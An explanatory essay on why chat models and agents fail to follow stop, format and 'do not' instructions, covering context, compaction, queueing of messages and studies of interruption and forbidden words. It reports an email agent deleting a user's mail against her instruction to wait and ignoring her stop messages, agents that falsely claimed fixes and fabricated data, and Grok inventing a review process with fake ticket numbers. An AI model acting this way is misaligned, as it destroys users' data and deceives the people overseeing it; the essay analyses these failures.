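# Why chat models ignore stop and format instructions, and what this says about their factual drafts

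## How a chat model receives a request, a correction and a stop

A chat model is a computer program that replies to typed messages. It uses a large language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has trained that model further to hold conversations. Users steer ChatGPT, Claude and similar products almost entirely through words, a practice known as prompting. They use the same text box to ask questions, specify length and genre, complain about the last answer and tell the model to stop.

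Chat models usually follow a user's instructions. When they don't, it can look like disobedience. Fortune (2024) described complaints from dozens of ChatGPT users on Reddit, such as asking for a short summary and receiving an essay. One user who wrote "much shorter, 3-4 sentences max" got a paragraph of ten sentences. Models have changed a lot since then, but the complaints still raise the questions of how far a user's words control the output and whether a model that ignores those words is also less reliable about facts.

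### A constructed example

In a hypothetical exchange, a user types, "Write a 600-word factual account of the 1889 Johnstown flood." The main facts are well known. On May 31, 1889, after days of heavy rain, the South Fork Dam failed 14 miles upstream of Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and the flood killed 2,208 people. The model instead makes up a scene in which a telegraph clerk named Edwin Marsh hears a roar from up the valley, thinks of his daughter and taps out a last warning as water comes under the door.

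The user types, "Stop. Non-fiction only." The next reply opens with an apology and a promise to keep to the facts. It continues with a second scene, under the heading "A factual account", in which Marsh, who is still an invented character, clings to a roof and reflects that 2,208 people have died, which is the correct figure.

### From the request to the reply

The surrounding program cuts the request into tokens, such as words or pieces of words (OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025), and passes them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. For token number n, this is written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and it means that the same request sent twice can produce two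 different drafts. A program can instead take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. With either method, each added token affects which tokens are likely to follow. For example, after "Marsh looked up from his key", another sentence about Marsh is far more probable than a table of property losses.

Some tokens never appear on the user's screen. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models lists tokens that mark the start and end of a message, and one that marks the end of the model's answer. When the program running the model meets this end-of-turn token, it stops the model. A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the model. Under the Model Spec, the model generates the signal to end its turn, while the application sets the label saying who is speaking. No setting therefore enforces a request for 600 words, and the reply ends near that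 length only if the end-of-turn token becomes the probable next token around that point.

Developers can impose cruder limits from outside. Anthropic's documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a cap on the number of tokens and the "stop sequence", a string that the developer registers in advance and that ends the reply when the model writes it. Anthropic's sample code uses END and STOP as stop sequences, but a user who types STOP does not trigger them.

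The model retains nothing of the conversation between turns. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history again with every request. Under a beta option, Anthropic's server can keep the history, and the program sends only what is new. The text that the model reads before it writes is called the context, and it includes the model's own earlier answers. In an example from OpenAI's format guide, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2. The input for the second answer contains the first question, the first answer, the second question, and an open header where the next reply will go. Some models have a reasoning mode in which they write intermediate working before the answer, and that working is normally left out of the next turn's input. A developer can also write answers that the model never gave and put them into the history.

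In the Johnstown exchange, the context for the second reply contains a ten-word request, a story of about 600 words, a three-word correction and any text the product has added. The correction and the phrase "factual account" in the request both make another story less likely, but the first story is many times longer than the two messages together, and a model tends to produce more of the kind of text already in its context. The correction also leaves out the subject, Johnstown, and the length, so the model has to take both from the first message.

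A chat model often receives text that the user never sees before the user's first message, such as a system message from the company that runs the model or instructions from the developer of the application. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the highest authority to OpenAI's own root rules, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. The assistant's own messages have no authority. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one applies. By this standard the second scene is a clear failure, because the user's latest instruction outranks the story that came before it. The one exception would be if a hidden developer message had ordered vivid historical vignettes, because that instruction would outrank the user's. The user would have no way of knowing about it.

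A ranking like this works only to the extent that training has built it into the model. After only its first stage of training, a language model merely continues text, and it might well continue an essay question with another essay question. Instruction tuning is the later training that teaches it to answer requests. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes how researchers first adapted models to new tasks by rewording the input, then trained them on broad collections of tasks written in ordinary language, and used human feedback to bring the output closer to what users intended. This training gives the model a strong tendency to comply, but it can still fail to do so.

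OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target that production models do not yet fully reflect. Training may lag behind the Spec, which usually aims up to three months ahead of the models. It may also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right output in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

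### Typing "stop" and pressing stop

A stop button acts on the program, which cancels generation. The model reads nothing and needs no training for this to work.

A chat model receives a typed "stop" as more text, normally at the next turn, after the reply that provoked it has ended. The message also triggers another reply. The program sends the conversation history with "stop" at the end, followed by an open header for the reply, and the model has to produce something. The least it can produce is an end-of-turn token with almost nothing before it. Anthropic documents empty replies of two or three tokens, typically after a tool has returned a result. But a message from a person normally gets an answer in words, and an apology is a common answer to a complaint.

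A user of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, described trying to stop the model in *From Lazy Inaction to Wild Overzealousness*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. When the user asked it to stop and let them explain, the model often began repeating itself, and a very harsh command ended the loop only some of the time. When the user asked why it had not waited, it apologised and wrote more. This is one frustrated person's account of an old model. The user was also working with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that carries its maker's instructions, and those instructions may have contributed to the behaviour.

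The delay matters more when the model is working as an agent, able to call tools that search the web, send email or delete files. The Model Spec describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, the result is added to the conversation, and the program runs the model again until the model ends its turn. A single turn can hold a long series of actions, and a "stop" typed during it reaches the model only if the program lets the message in. OpenAI also wants every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer and any sub-agents to respect stop-work requests.

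A further difficulty is that "stop" has at least four meanings, and compliance with one may be a failure under another.

| Meaning of "stop" | Fuller wording | What would satisfy the user |
|---|---|---|
| End this reply | "That's enough text" | Generation ends at once |
| Drop this habit | "No more invented scenes" | The present task continues without them, and so do later ones |
| Abandon this task | "Forget about the flood" | No further account of any kind |
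| Halt an action under way | "Don't delete anything else" | No further deletions, including any that are already in the queue |

A user who writes "Stop. Non-fiction only" still wants the account but wants the model to drop a habit. A bare "Stop" would have left this unclear, and "Understood, I'll leave it there" would have been a reasonable reply. A stop button is the right way to end a reply, but it can't correct a habit, because only words can tell the model what the habit is. The words have to keep affecting its replies in later turns, and they have to name the unwanted thing to forbid it, which causes other difficulties. When an action is under way, a button helps only if the program connects it to the tools as well as to the text, and neither a button nor a written instruction can recall an email that has already been sent.

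### Three reasons for the second scene

The instruction may not have been in the context. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the program truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI notes that the user may be unaware of this. Other programs use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary that may omit the instruction. Neither is likely to explain an exchange as short as the Johnstown one, but both would be among the first things to check in the fortieth turn of a long project.

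Alternatively, the instruction was in the model's input but something else outweighed it. "Non-fiction only" presumably raises the probability of an opening such as "On May 31, 1889", but the first scene, a hidden developer message or a habit from training may raise the probability of another scene by more. Sampling is also random, so even if that opening had a probability of 90 percent, the model would begin some other way one time in ten.

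Alternatively, the model may have obeyed in form only. The apology, the heading and the correct death toll all look like responses to the correction, but the genre has not changed. The Model Spec asks models to respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and here the model supplied a label without following either. The ten-sentence answer the Reddit user received is a milder case, because it was shorter than an essay but still more than twice the limit.

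These three are hard for a user to tell apart. A developer can rule out a missing instruction by reading what the program sent, but the user of a finished product rarely can. The model's explanation is poor evidence. In *I found a glitch which I asked ChatGPT to explain*, a forum user asked why replies kept coming after a request to stop writing, and posted ChatGPT's answer that the model could not correctly interpret the command. ChatGPT sampled that answer like any other text, without inspecting the system behind it, and could have written the same sentence in any of the three cases.

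### Controllability, refusal and ambiguity

Controllability is the degree to which a user's instructions determine the features of the output that the user cares about, and it can differ between features. Both Johnstown replies are on the right subject and may well be the right length, but they are in the wrong genre. That makes them off-request output, meaning answers of a different kind from the one the user asked for.

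A stricter version comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as such a system. At turn t, the conversation is in a state xₜ, the user supplies an input uₜ, and a function h measures the feature of interest, yₜ = h(xₜ). For length, h is a count. A value of y is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of inputs leads to it. The system is controllable on a set of values if every value in the set is reachable from every opening. Calibration is a separate property. A system is calibrated if its output tracks the request, so that asking for eight words yields eight.

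Requiring this for every opening is strict, so they also define a relaxed condition that requires it for only a large share of openings. Their toy example has four openings (a blank start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and requests for sentences of one to ten words. If exactly three of the four openings can lead to lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, those four lengths are the controllable set at a tolerance of 25 percent.

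In these terms, the Johnstown user mainly has a calibration problem. Some wording would almost certainly get a factual account out of the model, so the genre is reachable. But the obvious wording failed, and wording that would work is little help to a user who doesn't know it.

Cheng and colleagues then asked three small open models for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the score requested and the score produced. Without worked examples in the first request, none of the three became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did and SmolLM3-3B did not, but even then the corrections often overshot the target. Larger models in the Qwen family did better, but the largest they tried, with 14 billion parameters, still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

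I would not apply those numbers to the big commercial systems, because the models tested are tiny by comparison, a decimal score for formality is an odd thing to ask for, and another neural network did the scoring. Cheng and colleagues confine their guarantees to the settings they tested. The contrast between tasks is more informative. Gemma3-4B was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfect when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length. Greedy decoding and sampling gave broadly similar results, so chance was not the main problem.

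A refusal, in which the model or a safety filter declines the request, can also look like a failure to follow instructions. Anthropic's interface reports a refusal by its safety classifiers under a separate stop reason, along with the policy category that triggered it, so the developer's program can react. Off-request output triggers no such signal, so the scene about Marsh would arrive with the ordinary label for a completed reply. In some complaints, the model neither declines the task nor simply does it. *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, another post on OpenAI's forum, gives one user's side of such a case. The user reports asking ChatGPT for a simple piece of drafting, getting opinions on what the draft should say, and arguing with it for more than an hour.

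The other is an ambiguous request. "Tell me the story of the Johnstown flood" could mean a history or a tale. The Model Spec recommends answering unclear requests with a robust answer or a safe guess, stating the assumptions and asking a clarifying question where it would help. This request doesn't rule out a scene with a telegraph clerk, though that would be a poor guess. Asking for a "factual account" does rule it out, and "Non-fiction only" repeats the restriction.

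## An email agent that kept deleting after it was told to stop

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she typed three instructions telling it to stop. Yue is director of alignment at Meta, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and runs commands on the user's own computer. Users instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

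Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog, with a description of her screenshot. She had first tried the agent on what she called her toy inbox, where it had worked well. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, it began running commands and posted each one in the chat. One command included a comment with a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list.

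At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on and told it to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it there.

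Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on a single press report, describes an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, but the OECD labels that text AI-generated. Yue's own posts, as Willison quotes them, give no number.

### How compaction can remove an instruction

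Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and that the agent lost her original instruction while compacting.

Agents quickly fill a model's context window, the number of tokens it can read at once, because every tool call and every result counts against it, as Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains for a different agent program. Once a request no longer fits, the company serving the model rejects it and the session stalls. Compaction is the usual remedy, and in OpenClaw it works roughly as follows:

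1. The agent searches the inbox, and the program adds each batch of results to the context.
2. Compaction starts automatically when the session nears the limit, or when the model returns an error because the context is already too long.
3. Before compacting, the program can run a silent extra turn in which the model saves lasting notes to disk.
4. The program replaces the older turns with a summary and keeps the recent messages intact.
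5. It may then retry the request that did not fit, using the shorter context.

According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk, but on its next turn the model sees a summary of the older messages followed by the newer messages in full. Yue gave her instruction before the agent started on the inbox, so it was among the oldest messages. It could affect the next command only if the summary repeated it or the agent had saved it in its notes.

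A summary can describe the job correctly and still leave out the instruction to wait for permission. An example is "The user wants old email cleared from this inbox, except for the keep list." If a model reads that summary followed by a series of its own recent search commands, deleting the email is the natural next step.

This also explains why the toy inbox was a poor test. Suppose each email uses 200 tokens and the window holds 200,000. An inbox of 50 emails then uses 5 percent of the window, while an inbox of 5,000 would need five times the window. In the small trial, the agent waited for approval while the instruction was still in its window. Compaction never ran, so the trial didn't test whether the agent would still wait afterward.

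Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, but the posts Willison quotes don't show the summary or how she knew what it had left out. OpenClaw saves the summary in the session transcript, so she could have checked. If she relied on the agent's own explanation instead, her evidence is much weaker, for the same reason that ChatGPT's account of its failure to stop was weak evidence. It is also possible that the summary kept the instruction and the model deleted the emails anyway.

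### What happened to the stop messages

Compaction removes old messages and keeps recent ones. The stop messages were the newest in the conversation, so compaction alone does not explain why the agent kept deleting over the next three minutes.

OpenClaw's code offers a better explanation. The program first compares each incoming message with a list of abort phrases. If the message matches one, the program ends the run itself, as a stop button would. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from about the time of the incident, shows that the earlier list had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to be one of those words, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

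None of Yue's three messages qualified. Two contained the word "stop", but with other words around it. The change added those two phrases to the list, and the developers added the third soon afterwards, according to the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1 (OpenClaw, 2026).

| Message | Original list | After the first change | Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Aborts the run | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
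| "Do not do that" | Ordinary text | Ordinary text | Aborts the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Ordinary text | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Ordinary text | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

The developers did not mention Yue in either place, but the match with her wording is too close to be a coincidence. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) of February 25 carried both her story and the new release. If she had sent only the word "stop", the program would probably have ended the run. She was more explicit, as most people would be with an assistant that didn't stop, and the extra words meant her message didn't match anything on the list.

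The matching is strict because a program that aborted on any message containing "stop" would also abort on "Don't stop until you've finished the March folder". The developers kept the exact matching and lengthened the list, which now includes phrases in several other languages, but a user in a hurry can still write a stop request that isn't on it.

A setting determined how OpenClaw handled a message that wasn't on the list. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), dated January 3, lists several modes for messages that arrive during a run. The default, "collect", held them until the run had finished and then gave them to the model together as one new turn. If Yue's copy used that default, the model would have received "Do not do that", along with her other messages, only after the run that deleted her email had finished.

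In another mode, "steer", the program passes the user's new message to the model during the run. According to OpenClaw, it adds the message to the context only after carrying out the model's current tool calls. The January version also cancelled tool calls that had not yet started, but a command already running would have continued. If the line about looping "until we clear everything old" belonged to a single command that repeated the deletion, the model would have had no chance to stop until the loop ended.

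I think the stop messages most likely had no effect because they were waiting in a queue. Yue's 6:00 message was a question, and a chat model that receives "Can you describe what you're doing" will nearly always answer. Willison's description of the screenshot mentions commands but no answer, which fits the queue explanation. A model that had received the messages and kept deleting anyway would probably have replied.

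That inference depends on settings Yue has not described in those posts. The documentation is seven weeks older than the incident, and she may have changed the mode or run a version that behaved differently. Her session log would settle this because it should record when each message entered the model's context.

OpenClaw has since changed the default, which is "steer" in the current version of its *Command queue*. A message sent during a run now normally reaches the model before its next decision, though tools that are already running still finish. Users who want every new message to abort the current run can choose "interrupt" mode. An abort also has limits, since OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to run a separate kill command for background processes it has started.

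### A cancel button that did not cancel

According to the OpenClaw account above, the program worked as its developers had designed it, but the design was poorly suited to emergencies. An ordinary bug can look the same to the user. In *Can't stop ai bot streaming*, a thread on the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, Don reported that a bot using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had been writing random text for over an hour. Whenever Don clicked the pause button, the text stopped for a second and then continued.

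Don had set the temperature too high. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a high value makes unlikely tokens more likely. This explains the nonsense, and it may also have made the model less likely to produce the end-of-turn token at the right moment. Restarting the software ended the stream, but the button had failed because of a separate bug. A developer named Sam reproduced the bug, wrote that "cancel is not canceling", and traced it to a mistake he had made while reorganising the code. He then fixed the function and added an automated test.

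Here the cause is clear, because the developer could reproduce the failure and fix it without changing the model. Don had also pressed a button, so the failure could not have come from the wording of an instruction. To the user, though, the Discourse bot and the email agent looked much the same. Both kept going after a clear order to stop, and both times the remedy was to shut down the software from outside.

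### When the message does reach the model

If Yue's copy had been in "steer" mode, the model would have read her messages between commands, but it might still not have stopped. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of how well models in reasoning mode cope with messages that arrive while they are still working on an answer.

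They first let a model work through a problem and recorded its reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off at a chosen point, between 10 and 90 percent of the way through, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue reasoning and give an answer. They mainly measured how often that answer was correct for each type and time of interruption.

The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition, and from a programming test called LiveCodeBench. The main results cover three models with public weights, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Most commercial models could not be tested because outsiders cannot interrupt their reasoning through the interfaces provided.

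The bluntest interruption closed the reasoning section and required an answer. Accuracy was generally better the later this happened. But on harder problems, models cut off early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times as long as normal. In programming tasks, they reasoned in the code comments. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage", and it meant that a user waiting for a quick answer was no better off.

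Wu and colleagues also tried a gentler interruption, asking the model to answer faster but letting it continue reasoning. Qwen and GPT-OSS generally complied, while Magistral changed little. The shorter reasoning did not reduce accuracy on easy problems, but accuracy fell by up to 30 percent on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Much of the loss came from what the researchers call "panic", in which the model drops its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. They count a case as panic if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of its remaining context. In one AIME test, Qwen3-8B did this in 3.8 percent of cases, and in 13.1 percent when it had also been told to keep its reasoning terse.

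A model that panics follows the instruction to hurry but gives a worse answer, so obedience is not necessarily a sign of a reliable answer. Someone who asks for a factual account and then tells the model to be quick may get a faster but less accurate one, although the experiment tested only mathematics and code.

The third type of interruption changed the problem. In one example, a jury gave scores from 0 to y, and a message sent while the model was working corrected the range to 1 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when such corrections came late. In many of the failures, the model produced text questioning whether the correction was right and continued with the old version, a pattern that Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt". When the correction came 30 percent of the way through, this pattern accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors that followed. It occurred even though the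 models' opening instructions were to expect updates from the user and use them. GPT-OSS did it much less than the others.

After the correction, the researchers inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets but only reduced it on the AIME and the programming tasks. Model size also mattered up to a point. Qwen3-1.7B struggled with updates, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both responded to them properly.

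So a model can receive a message in the middle of a task and still be influenced more by the work already in its context. Yue's agent might therefore have continued even in "steer" mode, but these results don't show that it would have. The models tested were answering a single question without tools, and no one asked them to abandon the task. "Stop" is also easier to act on than a changed number in a mathematics problem, because the model doesn't have to redo any earlier work.

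### How often people interrupt agents

The best figures on ordinary use come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The sessions come from over 700 public software projects and contain more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. They objected much more often after it had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46 percent of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent.

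Interruptions may be rare partly because most turns end before the user has time to object. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten took less than a minute and a half. One in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or more. Yue spent longer trying to stop her agent than most of these turns lasted. A working stop command matters most in long runs, and a user who tries out an agent on small jobs will hardly ever need one.

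Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong, for example because they have just thought of a better idea. Baumann and colleagues counted how often users interrupted but did not report how often the agent failed to stop when they did, so the 4.5 percent is not an estimate of how often people find themselves in Yue's position. The participants were also early adopters who worked on public code and chose to publish their session logs. People who use an agent on their email may behave quite differently.

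### Why nearly 700 incidents do not give a failure rate

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered thousands of posts from X in which users described deceptive behaviour by AI systems, according to Common Dreams (2026). They identified nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They called the behaviour "scheming", which covered lying to users and disobeying their commands, and found it nearly five times as often at the end of the period as in October.

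Some of the incidents involve false statements more than ignored orders. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault, then made up data to support the claim. Grok, the chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user for months that people were reviewing her suggested edits to xAI's online encyclopedia. It gave her ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that did not exist.

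These cases show that such failures happen to people outside the laboratory, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many failures occurred and how many times one could have occurred. A collection of posts includes only some of the failures and doesn't record the number of opportunities for failure. If the 700 incidents came from 7 million sessions, the rate would be one in 10,000, but if they came from 700 million, it would be one in a million. Both figures would be too low if most people whose agents misbehave never post about it.

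The fivefold increase has the same problem. The number of incidents found is N = U × f × p, where U is the number of sessions, f is the share that go wrong, and p is the chance that the researchers find a post about a failure. Suppose the use of agents tripled over the six months, and growing interest in rogue AI made people two-thirds more likely to post about a failure. The count would then rise fivefold even if the agents failed no more often than before. The failure rate could have risen too, but we can't separate these causes using the posts alone.

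The researchers also rely on what users could see. Yue's three messages telling the agent to stop may have been in a queue at the time, and in that case the model had not yet received any of them. But anyone reading her story, which was trending on X within days, would reasonably count it as an agent that disobeyed three orders to stop.

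## Why a forbidden word still appears

When someone asks for the capital of France in one word and adds "Do not say Paris", a small chat model will often answer "Paris" anyway. The instruction is a negative constraint, which, like "Stop writing fiction", rules something out without saying what should replace it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often one model breaks such instructions and looked inside the network for the cause. The study first appeared in January, but in November Rana corrected several errors in the analysis and reran every experiment, so quotations of the earlier results are out of date.

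### The pull of the obvious word

Rana assembled 2,500 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with one natural answer. Some were idioms, such as "Don't count your chickens before they ____", and others asked for facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Rana first ran each prompt without any restriction and recorded the probability that the model would give the expected word. This probability, written P₀, is what Rana calls semantic pressure. It adds up the different ways of writing the word, such as "hatch" and "Hatch", but leaves out longer words that begin with the same letters, such as "hatchet". Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. This formula gives the fitted probability p that an answer contains the forbidden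 word:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a word that the model would probably not have used, say P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6.5 percent. For a word that the model would almost certainly have used, with P₀ = 0.95, the sum is −0.33 and p is about 42 percent.

The measured rates follow the same trend, though less smoothly. The model broke the rule in 5 percent of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. The rate stayed at about 21 or 22 percent when P₀ was between 0.4 and 0.8. Individual prompts also varied widely around the curve, so a user can't use the formula to predict whether a particular ban will work.

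Even at P₀ = 1, the formula gives a violation rate of only 45 percent, so the instruction worked more often than not, including on the hardest prompts. The curve never falls below 5 percent, which implies that banning a word the model would hardly ever have used could make it more likely to appear. That minimum would be weak evidence by itself, because a curve of this shape can't reach zero, but Rana also found cases where banning a word made it more likely to appear.

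### What goes wrong inside the network

To study the failures, Rana compared P₀ with P₁, the probability of the same word after the ban. The model's greedy answer broke the rule on 624 prompts and obeyed it on the other 1,876. The failures divide into three groups:

- In 27 percent, the ban raised the word's probability, for example from 0.1 to 0.6. Rana calls this priming, because naming the word seems to prompt the model to say it.
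- In 40 percent, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. A fall from 0.95 to 0.6 would count. Rana calls this override.
- In the remaining 33 percent, the ban lowered the probability by 0.1 or less, or not at all.

*Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) gives a clear example of priming. A model with 3 billion parameters was asked which red berries grow on small, green bushes. Its likely answers included cranberries and strawberries, but not raspberries. When the prompt also included an instruction not to use the word "raspberries", "raspberries" became the most likely answer.

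Priming accounts for only about a quarter of Rana's failures, though it is an appealing explanation because people have a similar difficulty when told not to think of a pink elephant. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13 percent of the successes. The model's attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier parts of the text, is not a useful sign of priming. It gave more weight to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. The January version had not checked the successes.

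Failures and successes differ late in the network. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention component and a feed-forward component, which works on one position in the text at a time. Both can raise or lower a word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. On prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, Rana measured their contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer. In successes, the feed-forward component added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. In failures, the figures were 12.4 and 0.8. The two groups had looked nearly identical without the ban, so the ban had reduced the push towards the word much more in the successes.

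Those measurements show a correlation. To test the cause, Rana used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Rana copied the state at the point of answering from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. Copying the early layers had no effect. When the model had obeyed the ban, copying the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, because it removed the effect of the ban. When the model had used the word anyway, copying a late layer lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the state at that layer had favored the forbidden word more with the ban than without it.

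The patching result makes priming look more common than it is. Rana chose 50 prompts from each of five levels of pressure, half of them failures where possible, so at most about 25 of the 125 failures came from the top level. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures came from that level. Priming is typical of low-pressure failures, which make up a much larger share of the patching sample. Part of the difference between failures and successes also follows from how failure is defined, since the forbidden word can be the top answer only if the ban has left its probability high.

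### From one word to a whole genre

Rana tested one model on one-word answers. The formula can't give the chance that "no fiction" will fail, because no single word's probability could serve as P₀ for a whole genre, and a story can break the rule without containing the word "fiction".

Two parts of the finding probably do carry over. A ban works against what the model would otherwise write, so it should be hardest to enforce where the model's habit is strongest. Naming a word may also make the model more likely to use it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes the same effect for whole topics. Mentioning a topic in the prompt makes the model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it. In the paper's main example, a user wants to discuss British universities and not American ones.

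A longer answer also gives the model more chances to fail. If each sentence in a 40-sentence account had an independent 2 percent chance of containing an invention, the chance of an account with no inventions would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. The sentences are not independent, because an invented character who appears in one sentence is likely to return in the next.

### Asking, blocking and altering the model

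In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared banning words in the prompt with two other ways of keeping them out of a model's output. They used Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using any of the related words listed on a card. They asked two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, to describe the words on 194 cards from the Italian edition in up to 30 words each. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without its reasoning mode.

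The first method listed the forbidden words in the prompt and also ruled out words with the same root. The second blocked the words during generation. One version set the probability of every token that matched a forbidden root to zero. The other checked each word after the model finished it and went back to replace any that broke the rule.

The third method changed the model's internal representations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. They found the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word and pushed the model's activity away from those features as it wrote. In this condition, the prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

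The table gives the percentage of descriptions that avoided the forbidden words, their relatives and the answer itself.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Blocking while writing | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Altered representations | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

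The prompt worked far better here than on Rana's hardest questions, probably because a description can be worded in many ways, whereas "the capital of France is" has one good ending. Reasoning also helped, perhaps because it lets the model check a draft against the list before answering. Blocking left almost no forbidden words, and nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the answer, which nobody had told the models to avoid.

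Even when the models obeyed the ban, their descriptions were often poor clues. Candussio and colleagues asked eight people to guess the words from the models' descriptions. The participants guessed correctly 38 percent of the time when the researchers had blocked words during generation, 31 percent when they had altered the model's representations, and 23 percent when they had put the ban in the prompt. When other people wrote the descriptions, 85 to 95 percent of guesses were correct. The researchers suggest that blocking forces a model to find a precise paraphrase, while a ban in the prompt makes its descriptions cautious and vague.

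Descriptions that gave away too much could explain both of the better scores. With blocking, gpt-oss-20b gave away the answer in up to 17.5 percent of its descriptions. With altered representations, 31 percent of Gemma's descriptions contained a forbidden word, and the game forbids those words because they are good clues.

Blocking and altered representations also caused new errors. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so blocking in advance removed 2,171 tokens, including many ordinary words. About 6 percent of the descriptions written with blocking switched into another language, as did 45 percent of those written with altered representations. Some descriptions were fluent but completely wrong. With blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. A check for forbidden words would not have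 caught this error, because the description obeyed every rule on the card.

A computer can block a word by searching for it, but it can't block a genre this way, because an invented scene and a true account of the same flood use mostly the same words.

### The em dash

Users long complained that ChatGPT put em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, into almost everything it wrote. Many readers took them as a sign of machine-written text. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that telling ChatGPT to stop didn't help, and heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI knew of the problem but had been unable to solve it.

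On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when a user's custom instructions (standing preferences entered in the settings) forbid em dashes. Two days earlier, the company had begun releasing a new model, which it claimed in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) was better at following instructions. OpenAI was more careful than Altman when it confirmed the change, and said only that ChatGPT was now "better at not using em dashes" with such custom instructions. Digital Trends warned that the same request typed into a conversation might not work.

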